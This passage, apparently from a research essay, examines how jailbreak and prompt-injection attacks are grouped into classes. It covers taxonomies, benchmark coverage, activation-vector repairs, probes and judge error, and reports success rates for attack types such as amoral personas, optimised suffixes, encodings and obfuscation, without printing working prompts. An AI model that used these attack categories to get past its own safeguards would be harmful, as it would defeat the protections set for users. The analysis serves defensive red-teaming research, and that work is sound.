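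The date cutoff makes this a better test than fitting a dictionary to attacks it already contains, but it leaves room for doubt. Describing a single new skill takes five to seven primitives, when one should be enough if the skill were simply an old one under another name. And 397 primitives allow about five trillion sets of six, so some set may come close to almost any description of a persuasive or deceptive prompt. Running the same dictionary on skills from ordinary prompt-writing advice would show how much of its success is specific to jailbreaks. If it explained those skills equally well, the plateau would be weak evidence that attackers are running out of ideas.

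The training experiment is stronger evidence because it changes a model and measures the effect. Dabas and colleagues combined primitives to rewrite harmful requests and trained models on these combinations instead of on isolated attack examples. They report that the models became substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several turns, and still rarely refused harmless requests. According to the project page, the trained models were Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, both small and now old. One of them resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini did, and needlessly refused requests at a similar rate.

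The researchers attribute the improvement to covering more skills, not just to using more data. They also found that examples with a single trick gave too little protection against attacks that combine several. A developer who trained on one typical prompt from each cluster could have the same problem. But the result doesn't establish that each of the 397 primitives exploits a different weakness, because a varied training set could help a model even if many of them exploited the same one.

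### One category by rule

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes the opposite approach and assigns each attack to a single category. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe and justify this rule in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. Their taxonomy is a tree that sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model. It has four families: small changes to the wording, unusual encodings and formats, open attempts to override the rules, and attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt are arranged. They classify an attack that uses several mechanisms by its dominant one.

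The main reason is reproducibility. If people file the same attack under different categories, a benchmark's success rate for each category is hard to compare between laboratories or from year to year. Maple and colleagues also want to prevent inflated claims of coverage. If one prompt could belong to three categories, it could be counted as covering all three, even though the benchmark had never tested any of them separately.

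These are good reasons for a benchmark to have such a rule, but they are not evidence that each attack has only one mechanism. The researchers built the tree by sorting known attacks into a draft and flagging any that fitted several branches. They then sharpened the definitions, split or merged branches where that was not enough, and stopped only when every attack had exactly one place. They also excluded the attacks that would test the rule most severely, which are prompts that combine techniques with no clearly dominant one, and left them for a later version.

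*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps the rule and the tree, which now has eight categories and 17 leaves, the most specific mechanisms. The rule is easier to defend there than it would be for prompts collected from forums, because the benchmark's developers apply twelve chosen attacks to a fixed set of requests and know how each prompt was constructed. Someone sorting Shen and colleagues' collection has only the finished text, which several people have often edited.

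The four schemes differ in what they count as well as in how many labels they allow.

| Scheme | What receives a label | Number of kinds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Description of a tactic | 5,688 | About 6.3 per prompt |
| Dabas and colleagues | Extracted skill | About 397 | Five to seven per new skill |
| *SoK* | Stretch of text | 34 | Median of three per template |
| MLCommons | Whole attack | 17 | One per attack |

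Prompts generally get more labels when the list divides techniques more finely, so the average number of labels depends partly on the list. This table therefore doesn't show that chatbot users combine twice as many techniques as the people who write prompt injections.

### Whether people agree on the labels

Maple and colleagues argue, plausibly, that labellers agree less when categories overlap. Having to choose only one category can also make agreement harder, because two people may see the same techniques in a prompt and disagree about which is dominant.

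In the invented collection, suppose two people label every single-technique prompt correctly and choose at random between A and B for the ten prompts that combine them. They will agree on about 25 of the 30 prompts, or 83 percent, which looks high even though their agreement on the ten combined prompts is no better than chance. If a rule told them to choose A for all ten, they would agree on all 30 prompts, but their labels would still omit technique B from those ten.

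Damianakis and Psounis measured agreement when each template could have several labels. On 300 templates, their language model's labels matched one researcher's with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. This score gives partial credit. For example, if one labeller finds three techniques in a template and the other finds only two of those three, the score for that template is 2 × 2/(3 + 2), or 0.8. Overlapping labels can therefore be reasonably consistent.

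The 0.97 probably overstates the scheme's reliability somewhat. Micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, and nearly every injection contains a command, which labellers can hardly disagree about. The human labeller also helped design the taxonomy. A harder test would be to have two outsiders label the prompts independently. If they then chose a dominant technique for each prompt, comparing their agreement on the two tasks would show directly which kind of label is more reproducible.

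*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports higher agreement among its human raters than expected, but they were judging whether a model's answers were harmful, so their agreement is not evidence about the attack categories.

### When one label is enough

A single label does little harm when it is used to organise a collection. It lets researchers count each attack once, draw a balanced sample or find old examples, and a poorly chosen category just makes the collection somewhat less convenient to use. A single label is also accurate for an attack that uses only one technique.

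Problems arise when someone reads a category's attack success rate as a measure of how strong a weakness is. Two models tested on the invented collection, with five of the combined prompts in group A and five in group B, can illustrate this.

| What gets past the model | A alone | B alone | Both | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A, with or without B | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
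| Only the combination | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

With the first model, B appears to work one time in five, although it contributes nothing. A developer could waste time fixing a weakness that does not exist. With the second model, both techniques appear to work a little, although each always fails without the other. Training the model to refuse A alone and B alone would not help, because it already does.

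A dominance rule might file all the combined prompts under A. This corrects the result for the first model, giving group A a success rate of 60 percent and group B a rate of 0. For the second model, the same rule gives 30 percent and 0, which attributes the successes to A alone even though the attack also needs B. The rule therefore works when the dominant technique is the one that gets past the model. A labeller who sees only the prompt can't tell whether it is, because the same prompt may succeed against two models for different reasons.

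A developer can keep one main label for counting and record the other techniques beside it. The success rates for A alone, B alone and both together would then distinguish the two models in the table, if the collection contains enough prompts of each kind. Forum collections often don't contain enough, because people share the combinations they think work and have little reason to post the parts separately. Researchers would have to write the missing prompts themselves. Even the 17 leaves of the MLCommons tree form 136 pairs, so researchers could test only some of the combinations and would need a reason for choosing them.

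## Whether different groups exploit different weaknesses in the model

Clustering uses only the text of the prompts, so Louvain would return the same communities whether the model refused all of them or none. The argument's fifth premise, that each group exploits its own failure in the model, therefore needs separate evidence, which three tests could provide.

1. Run the prompts on a model. If a group exploits one weakness, its members should succeed and fail together.
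2. Repair the model against one group. That group should stop working and the others should carry on.
3. Examine the model's internal state as it processes the prompts. Different groups should change it in different ways.

The second test most closely matches the definition of a vulnerability class, which is a set of attacks that a single fix stops. The other two tests are easier to run, but a group can pass them without exploiting a weakness of its own.

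### Success within a community

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of their 11 named communities and collected 1,950 answers per prompt from each model. They found that the communities' effectiveness varied by forbidden scenario, but they don't report how much results varied within a community.

Individual prompts varied widely in how often they succeeded. Of the 55 prompts, 15 succeeded on GPT-3.5 more than 95 percent of the time and another 22 more than 80 percent. The average over all 55 was 68.5 percent, so the other 18 can have averaged at most about 32 percent. Each community has five prompts, and 18 is not a multiple of five, so at least one community, and possibly many, has prompts on both sides of the 80 percent line.

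Shen and colleagues do give the success rate of the best prompt in two of the communities.

| Model | No jailbreak | Best "Advanced" prompt | Best "Toxic" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| PaLM2 | 0.528 | 0.910 | 0.881 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.884 | 0.864 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.897 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.864 | 0.950 |

The similar rates in the two columns are poor evidence of a shared weakness, because two attacks that nearly always work will have similar rates even if they work in different ways. The first column is also a problem because the models answered many of the "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 97 percent of the political lobbying questions when asked directly and only 90 percent with a jailbreak. Some of the prompts gave the model a role that had nothing to do with campaigning, and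 it stuck to the role.

Even a group whose members all had the same success rate might not pass the first test. One prompt could get answers to every question about fraud and none about malware, and another could do the reverse. Both could score 50 percent without ever succeeding on the same question. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in their *SoK* survey of jailbreaks that attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different vulnerabilities and need different defences. Testing a group therefore requires comparing its members' results question by question.

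### The same attacks on different models

The results also depend on the model tested. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) ran 26 types of jailbreak on seven open models, using 352 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage success rates for five of the types on four of the models.

| Type of jailbreak | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
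| Amoral persona | 97 | 92 | 98 | 68 |
| Optimised meaningless suffix | 86 | 86 | 59 | 13 |
| Instructions not to refuse | 84 | 73 | 48 | 32 |
| Poetry | 33 | 52 | 30 | 63 |
| Fixed output format | 26 | 71 | 36 | 69 |

The meaningless suffix beats the fixed output format by 59 points on Vicuna 13B but loses to it by 57 on MPT 7B. Part of this reversal comes from the researchers' limited computing budget, since a program has to search for each suffix and a longer search might have found better ones for MPT. The fixed-format attack needs no such search, yet its success also varied between models, from 71 percent of requests on the smaller Vicuna to 26 percent on the larger.

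Models from the same family often have similar weaknesses. *SoK*, the paper that introduced PIAtlas, states that each model has its own pattern of vulnerabilities, which depends more on family and training than on capability. It cites a report by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on a public competition that tested prompt injection against AI agents, not jailbreaks. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found similar weaknesses within families for jailbreaks spread over several turns. The GPT models it tested had nearly the same vulnerability profile, with a correlation of around 0.9 for most pairs, and the two Llama 2 models resembled each other. Llama 3, from the same developer, was more vulnerable than either Llama 2 model.

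Models in the same "family" can share things such as training data, safety training and sometimes an entire pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these factors in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 pretrained models, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data, with the three differing only in their random seed. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters each. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often it failed to refuse.

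Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the raw correlation r between models a and b by a measure of how consistent each model is with itself:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

The reliability ρ comes from comparing one half of a model's answers with the other half. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected value is 0.80.

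| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Same best template out of 91 | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 2.2% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 27% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | not reported | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data had a far larger effect on which jailbreak templates (reusable jailbreak texts) worked than new data did. When the researchers repeated one run with the same seed on different hardware, the resulting models resembled the originals only slightly more (0.844) than models from another seed did.

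The models still share most of their vulnerability. The 10 percent of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93 percent as often on a model from another run. So a researcher can use one model to find prompts that are generally strong, but can't reliably tell which is the strongest.

Another of their results may matter more for a map of strategies. 1,212 of the prompts combine one of the 91 templates with one of 300 harmful requests, so Chang and colleagues could estimate the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. Subtracting both left the effect of a particular template on a particular request. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run were more correlated than other pairs, by 0.210 before the subtraction and 0.525 after it. Some of a model's vulnerability is therefore specific to its pretraining run and narrower than a strategy, so a map with one entry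 per strategy leaves it out.

The models are small, and the program that judged their answers missed many refusals. Correcting for its errors lowers the average success rate from 0.528 to 0.278. The difference between runs remained when two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand, and when they used different safety training data.

The published data would also allow a better version of the first test. If two templates exploit the same weakness, both should do well on the models that have it and badly on those that don't. Someone could subtract each model's average success rate from its rate for each template, correlate all 4,095 pairs of templates across the 150 models, and check whether pairs in the same text cluster correlate more strongly than other pairs. This wouldn't require running the models again, because Chang and colleagues have released a label for every prompt.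 But the correlations for single pairs would be noisy, because the 150 models come from only 75 runs and each template has only 5 to 24 prompts.

Subtracting the average matters because some models are easier to jailbreak overall. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They placed models that answered test questions similarly near each other, then predicted each model's jailbreak success rate from its neighbours. Questions about any one category of harm helped predict success in the other categories, and harmless questions did about as well as a typical harmful category. The researchers conclude that the method captures how a model behaves in general. The study compares kinds of harmful request rather than jailbreak strategies,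 but it shows how the success rates of two unrelated attacks could rise and fall together across models merely because some models refuse more.

### A correction that stops the other types too

Ball and colleagues also nearly ran the second test. Their repair works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

1. For one type of jailbreak, take 282 harmful requests and write each with and without the jailbreak.
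2. Record the activations in a middle layer at the last token of both versions, and subtract the version without the jailbreak from the version with it.
3. Average the differences. The result is a list of numbers, the jailbreak vector, which describes how this type shifts the model's internal state.
4. Take new prompts, of this and other types, that have already succeeded. Run them again and subtract the vector from the activations at every token.

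Nearly every vector stopped nearly all attacks, including those of other types. If each type exploited its own failure, a vector from one type should have left the others working. On the four models in the main experiment, between 0 and 14 percent of the previously successful attacks still worked, averaged over all types. When the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length as a control, 57 to 71 percent still worked. On three Llama models with stronger safety training, the figures were 0 to 18 percent with jailbreak vectors and 57 to 85 percent with random ones.

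Vectors transferred even between attacks with almost no words in common. For example, a vector from the meaningless suffixes stopped persona attacks. Vectors also transferred between mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, two of the shortcomings in the domain-based taxonomy, which is evidence against treating them as separate vulnerability classes. However, the researchers left out jailbreaks that encode the request in another alphabet or cipher. These are the clearest examples of mismatched generalisation and perhaps the most likely to work differently.

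The Llama evidence is weaker than the ranges suggest, because few jailbreaks worked on those models and only two or three types were left to test. For one vector on Llama 3.2, an average of 17.78 percent of attacks still worked across three types, with a standard deviation of 30.79. This is possible only if the vector stopped every attack of two types and left 8 of 15 working for the third, about as many as a random vector would leave. With 15 examples, this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the third type exploited a different failure.

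Ball and colleagues looked for the shared mechanism in the model's recognition of harm. They built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording. On most of the models, successful jailbreaks moved the activations away from it, as though the request had become less harmful. They then removed this component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the experiment. If h is the harmfulness vector scaled to length 1 and v a jailbreak vector, the remainder is

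v − (v · h)h

The table gives the percentage of previously successful attacks that still worked after each correction.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen 14B | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 58 | 80 |

The corrections lose much of their effect on every model except MPT when the harmfulness component is removed. They still do better than a random vector, so the attacks must share something else. The attacks that reduced perceived harmfulness most also did not have the highest success rates. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing perceived harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one.

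The correction may stop these attacks together because it makes the model more inclined to refuse anything, rather than because it repairs a failure they share. When the researchers tested their harmfulness vector by adding it to the activations for harmless questions, the model refused those too. Most jailbreak vectors point partly in the opposite direction, so subtracting one also adds some perceived harmfulness. The random vector controls for noise but not for this general increase in refusals. On Qwen, where the correction stopped almost every attack, it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points. A better control would count how many harmless requests the corrected models refuse, and compare the results with those from subtracting vectors of failed jailbreaks.

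### Differences inside the model

The jailbreak types also differ inside the model, so by the third test they look separate. In the first version of their paper, Ball and colleagues plotted the activation differences for individual prompts and found that each type formed its own cluster in all four models. In the two Vicuna models, related types lay close together, with personas in one area and fiction in another.

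This result only weakly supports the fifth premise, because most types add the same text to every request. Similar additions will produce similar shifts in any model that responds to wording, so the clusters could again be families of edited text, this time measured inside the model. That explanation fits the meaningless suffixes less well, since they clustered even though each request has its own suffix. Ball and colleagues caution that clusters in the activations need not mean separate mechanisms. Their correction experiment supports this, because types that were far apart in the plot were stopped together.

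In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of separate mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded the activations of five open models at the end of each prompt. Then they trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations whether an attack will succeed. On attack methods that had appeared in training, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three of the models and at least 70 percent for the other two, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

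Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned something general by taking the ten most successful methods, leaving one out of training at a time, and testing the probe on it. Average accuracy usually fell below 70 percent and was often worse than guessing. They conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of the prompt. Probes for a Mistral model, which they describe as not safety-tuned, transferred better.

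A simpler reason a probe can fail to transfer is that it has learned which methods usually succeed, but nothing about why attacks work. Suppose one attack method succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. A probe that recognises the method and predicts its usual result will be right 90 percent of the time. Given a new method, it will predict the usual result of whichever known method looks most similar. If a successful attack resembles one that usually failed, the probe will do worse than chance. Success rates in the study varied enough for this to matter. On Gemma, the median method worked 4 percent of the time and the best one 35 percent. Training a probe on the successes and failures of a single method, then testing it on another, would remove most of this effect.

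### How the attacks can be both separate and shared

Kirch and colleagues ask whether the signs of a successful jailbreak are the same for every method, while Ball and colleagues ask whether one change to the model can stop every method. Their seemingly conflicting results can both be true if attacks begin in different ways but reach the same later step, which decides whether the model refuses.

Other research supports a common step of this kind. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (ICLR 2025), Yu, Do and colleagues found that various attacks work by weakening a single direction in the activations, which they call the refusal feature. They trained three models to refuse even with this feature removed, and the models became more resistant to a wide range of attacks. Ball and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Arditi and others, in which removing one direction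 from the activations was enough to jailbreak a model completely.

A toy example shows how the number of weaknesses can depend on the repair. Suppose a model gives every prompt a harm score and refuses when the score is above 5. A plain harmful request scores 9. Putting it in a story lowers the score to 3, because the model treats fiction as safe, and encoding it lowers the score to 2, because the model reads encoded text badly. One possible repair adds 4 to every score, so the model refuses both versions and they count as one weakness. Another trains the model to recognise harm in fiction, which raises the story's score to 8 but leaves the encoded request at 2, so they count as two.

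| Prompt | Original score | After adding 4 to every score | After training on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 9, refused | 13, refused | 9, refused |
| Same request in a story | 3, answered | 7, refused | 8, refused |
| Same request encoded | 2, answered | 6, refused | 2, answered |
| Harmless request | 2, answered | 6, refused | 2, answered |

The story and the code belong to one vulnerability class if we judge by the first repair, and to two if we judge by the second. Neither answer is wrong, but a developer would prefer the second repair because the first also stops the model from answering harmless requests. A probe trained on stories might well fail on encoded text in this model, as in the study by Kirch and colleagues, even though both attacks work by lowering the same score.

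On MPT, removing the harmfulness component hardly weakened the correction, so the step that jailbreaks share on that model must be something other than perceived harmfulness. Safety training may also change how much the attacks have in common. If it blocks the easiest shared route first, the jailbreaks that still work would be more varied, which would fit the Mistral exception and the leftover attacks on Llama 3.2. This is a guess from very few models, all small and released by 2024. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on closed models because they can't access the activations.

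A map with 11 named groups could therefore be a fair list of the ways attackers approach a model and still overstate how many fixes the model needs. Training on combined skills may have worked by fixing one weakness that the groups share or by fixing several separate ones.

### Repairs aimed at particular attacks

Developers often put a filter in front of a model instead of changing the model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested defences that learn from a few examples of new jailbreaks. Each defence first generates many similar jailbreaks from the examples. The best defence then trains a classifier to block such prompts before they reach the model. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like those it had seen and more than 15 on variants that differed more. For example, an attack that had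 worked 48 percent of the time would then work about 0.2 percent of the time in its known form and about 3 percent as a variant.

Grouping similar prompts is therefore useful for a filter, because one example helps most against prompts like it. But the filter doesn't change the model, so we learn little from this about the model's weaknesses. The headline result also doesn't show whether a defence against one strategy helps against another, because the classifier had an example of every strategy.

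OpenAI's changes in the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 seem to have had a similar effect. Of the 55 prompts from Shen and colleagues' 11 named communities, 39 fell below a 10 percent success rate, and the best of the 55 worked less than half the time. The sample from the small communities did slightly better on average, and three of its prompts still worked more than 80 percent of the time. A developer who checked only the named communities would have missed those three prompts.

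A full version of the second test would repair a model against each group in turn and measure the effect on attacks from every group. The table gives invented results for three groups. Each figure is the percentage of a group's successful attacks that a repair stops.

| Repair aimed at | Group A | Group B | Group C | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 5 | 80 | 1 |
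| Group B | 10 | 85 | 5 | 1 |
| Group C | 75 | 5 | 90 | 2 |

Here A and C belong to one vulnerability class and B to another, even if the texts of A and C look very different. If the map were right about all three, only the diagonal would be high. In Ball and colleagues' experiment almost every cell would be high, but without the last column, which is missing, we can't tell whether the groups share a weakness or the repair acts too broadly.

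The table need not be symmetrical either. A repair for a broad technique could also stop a narrow one that depends on it, while a repair for the narrow technique might not stop the broad one. For the 11 named jailbreak communities, the full test would take 11 repairs and 121 measurements, plus the checks on harmless requests. This is manageable on a small open model, but jailbreaks differ so much between pretraining runs that researchers would need to repeat the test on at least one other run before assuming the classes apply beyond one model.

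## Which safety claims a grouping of attacks can support

Several of the six premises have little evidence behind them, but a modest safety claim doesn't need them all. The premises are that similar text means a similar attack (1), the groups are in the data (2), they would reappear (3), each attack belongs to one group (4), each group exploits a different failure (5), and the groups cover the failures that matter (6). The table orders four claims that people might base on a grouping, from weakest to strongest.

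| Claim | Premises it needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| These prompts resemble one another | None | The texts and a similarity measure |
| This model resists group A better than group B | None for two fixed lists of prompts, 1 to 4 for two strategies | Success rates for many prompts from each group, all carrying the same requests |
| We tested this model against every known class | 1 to 5 | A list of classes, several attacks from each, and repairs that stop a whole class together |
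| No serious class remains untested | 1 to 6 | Capable attackers who look for something new and fail to find it |

### Clusters as a tool for building tests

Anyone can check that two prompts are similar by reading them. This similarity isn't evidence about any model, but it can still be useful. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that we cannot judge the quality of a clustering without knowing its purpose and intended use. They object to treating clustering as a mathematical problem separate from its applications. On this view, clusters that help a tester remove duplicates and vary the prompts are good for that purpose, whether or not they are real classes.

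Suppose a collection of 1,000 jailbreaks contains 600 edited copies of one popular text and 40 other families of ten prompts each. A tester who can run only 50 prompts and draws them at random will get about 30 copies of the popular text and miss about 24 of the 40 small families. Taking one prompt from each cluster covers all 41 families, with nine prompts left over.

This gain doesn't depend on the families being strategies. If the algorithm wrongly splits a family, the tester runs a few redundant prompts, and if it wrongly merges two, the test loses a little variety. But the sample no longer reflects what people post. The popular text makes up 60 percent of the collection but only one of the 41 prompts, so the sample's average success rate could be far from the collection's.

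*WILDTEAMING at Scale* used similarity in this practical way to compare programs that write jailbreaks. It counted two successful attacks as different if the similarity of their embeddings was below 0.75. For each number from one to five, it measured how often a program found that many different successful attacks for the same request in 30 attempts, and it averaged the five rates. A program that always finds one attack and never a second would score 20 percent. These are the results against Vicuna 7B, an early open model.

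| How the program works | Finds a successful attack | Average for one to five different attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Combines tactics from chat logs | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| Has a language model revise its failed attempts | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| Mutates a prompt written by a person | 89.3% | 19.4% |

The three programs have about the same success rate by the usual measure, although one of them hardly ever found a second different attack. The researchers who designed the new measure were also promoting the program that did best on it, which combines tactics. The measure is still useful as evidence of variety. But they also describe it as a way to assess how many of a model's vulnerabilities a program can discover, which is a much stronger claim, because five texts with a similarity below 0.75 may all exploit the same weakness.

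### Comparing resistance to two groups

If groups A and B are fixed lists of prompts, a tester can run both lists and compare the results. But if each group stands for a strategy, a few prompts have to represent many others, so the comparison depends on which prompts the tester chooses.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each named community. Success rates within a community could plausibly have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, given how widely they varied across all 55 prompts. The difference between two communities' averages would then have a standard error of 30 × √(2/5), or about 19 points, so even a gap of 35 points could be due to chance. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of prompts.

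*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, avoids some of the problems with clusters. Its taxonomy sorts attacks by mechanism, so nobody has to infer a shared strategy from similar text. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three had at most 31 billion parameters and five were larger.

The test used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard, with and without jailbreak attacks. An automated judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help with it. For most hazards, an answer counted as unsafe if either score was 2. MLCommons ran 12 attacks but left one out of the results because of a problem with the judge.

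The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent with one. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The results varied a good deal by category.

| Attack category | Unsafe answers, averaged over the eight systems |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format | 32.8% |
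| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of small change to the wording | 12.0% to 14.9% each |

MLCommons suggests that attacks succeed more often when they supply a justification or a structured format than when they only alter the surface of the request. That seems reasonable, but the results cover only 11 attacks in seven categories, an average of 1.6 per category. The 35.7 percent figure for role-play may therefore describe only one or two attacks. MLCommons also kept the settings for each attack that worked best on three development models, so other versions might succeed less often.

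A system that cannot read an encoded request will give a harmless answer, so a low success rate doesn't always mean resistance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* mentions this as a possible reason for the low success rates of encoding attacks. One way to check would be to encode harmless questions too. If a system answered those correctly and refused the harmful ones, the refusals would be real resistance.

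The published category rates also can't support a claim about any single model, because they average over all eight systems tested. MLCommons is withholding each system's results by category until it can publish them with margins of error. A buyer can't use this release to claim that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the eight, resists encoding attacks better than role-play attacks.

### What the averages hide

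The overall gap comes almost entirely from the three smaller systems, which had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally in the overall figure, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of those five, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without an attack.

These systems may be robust, they may have failed to understand some of the transformed requests, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 seems to have done. The judge may also have missed harm in encoded answers. MLCommons can't yet distinguish between these explanations. It recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system can be perfectly safe by doing nothing.

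The judge's errors make the percentages harder to interpret. On a set of answers labelled by people, it passed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. If the same error rates held in the benchmark and the true share of unsafe answers were p, the measured share would be

0.836p + 0.379(1 − p)

This is at least 37.9 percent for any p, but the benchmark measured 18.65 percent, so the error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's answers as a whole. The labelled set probably contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It consisted of 859 answers to jailbreak versions of only 15 requests, and one person labelled all but 40 of the answers. Nobody can correct the benchmark's figures without error rates that fit it.

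MLCommons warns against treating the percentages as precise and relies more on relative grades, because an error that affects every system equally partly cancels out when comparing systems. The error is less likely to cancel out when comparing attack categories, because encoded or oddly formatted answers are harder to judge.

The judge may also have affected the results for individual hazards. Without an attack, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.56 percent for violent crimes (three of 192 answers) to 20.31 percent for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to 14.78 to 22.66 percent. MLCommons explains that attacks have more refusals to overturn where systems normally refuse most often. But the rates would also move closer together if the judge wrongly flagged many safe answers to jailbreaks as unsafe.

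An earlier version of the benchmark measured a gap of 19.8 points for text systems, compared with 7.57 in the later version. MLCommons doesn't take the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

### Testing against every known class

Claiming to have tested every known class of attack requires a list of classes. Maple and colleagues point out that without one, an outside auditor cannot tell whether a set of attacks represents the possible attacks, and well-publicised kinds of jailbreak tend to crowd out less visible ones. Clusters could supply that list if the first four premises held. A taxonomy based on how attacks work doesn't depend on the first three, but its users still have to decide how many attacks are enough for each class.

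*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* ran at least one attack from each of its eight categories, but the judge could not handle one of the attacks, which left that attack's category without results. The 11 remaining attacks cover at most 11 of the taxonomy's 17 mechanisms, so at least six have no results. MLCommons states that it aims to cover the categories, not every mechanism or variant, and it plans to add more attacks.

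The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn jailbreaks, attacks through images, attacks on agents that use tools, and attacks that need access to a model's internals. All its attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, since MLCommons does not develop new ones. A developer could truthfully say that a model had been tested against at least one known attack from each of seven categories of single-prompt text jailbreaks.

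That statement is weaker than it may sound, because one attack can represent a category only if the other attacks in it exploit the same failure, which is the fifth premise. A model that refuses one role-play prompt may well answer another. Even adding a few typing errors to an old jailbreak nearly doubled its success against one release of GPT-3.5.

MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more meaningful, but it also prevents most readers from checking whether the chosen attacks represent their categories well. MLCommons partly addresses this by publishing the taxonomy and letting authorised auditors see the attacks.

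The same problem affects tests of prompt injection. *SoK* counted how many of the six PIAtlas classes appear in benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences for AI agents. It treated a class as present if at least 5 percent of a benchmark's templates used it.

| Benchmark | Templates | PIAtlas classes, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 4 |
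| AgentDyn | 11 | 4 |

The number of prompts is a poor guide to coverage. The largest of these benchmarks covers only two classes, while one early collection of 20 templates covers all six. AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four, but those counts depend on a few templates, since obfuscation occurs in only three AgentDojo templates and one AgentDyn template. None of the four benchmarks contains an injection that places the model in an invented role or situation.

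Damianakis and Psounis conclude that a defence's score on one agent benchmark is evidence about two to four ways of subverting a model, not about prompt injection in general. They recommend publishing the share of templates in each class next to the score. This would take little work and would show readers which classes a test had left out.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The strongest claim is that no serious class of attack remains untested. A fixed list is poor evidence for this because the claim is about attacks that nobody has collected, and attackers adapt. Damianakis and Psounis compared the 4,663 templates from curated benchmarks with a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past a simulated email assistant's defences and could revise their attempts.

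| Class | Curated benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Imitating a trusted source through format | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Invented role or situation | 14% | 4% |
| Constraints on the form of the response | 8% | 12% |

A developer who used the curated templates to prepare for this competition would have practised mostly on the wrong attacks. Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, since ASB has almost no obfuscation. Without ASB's templates, obfuscation would make up about 9 percent of the curated set, which is still far below 69 percent.

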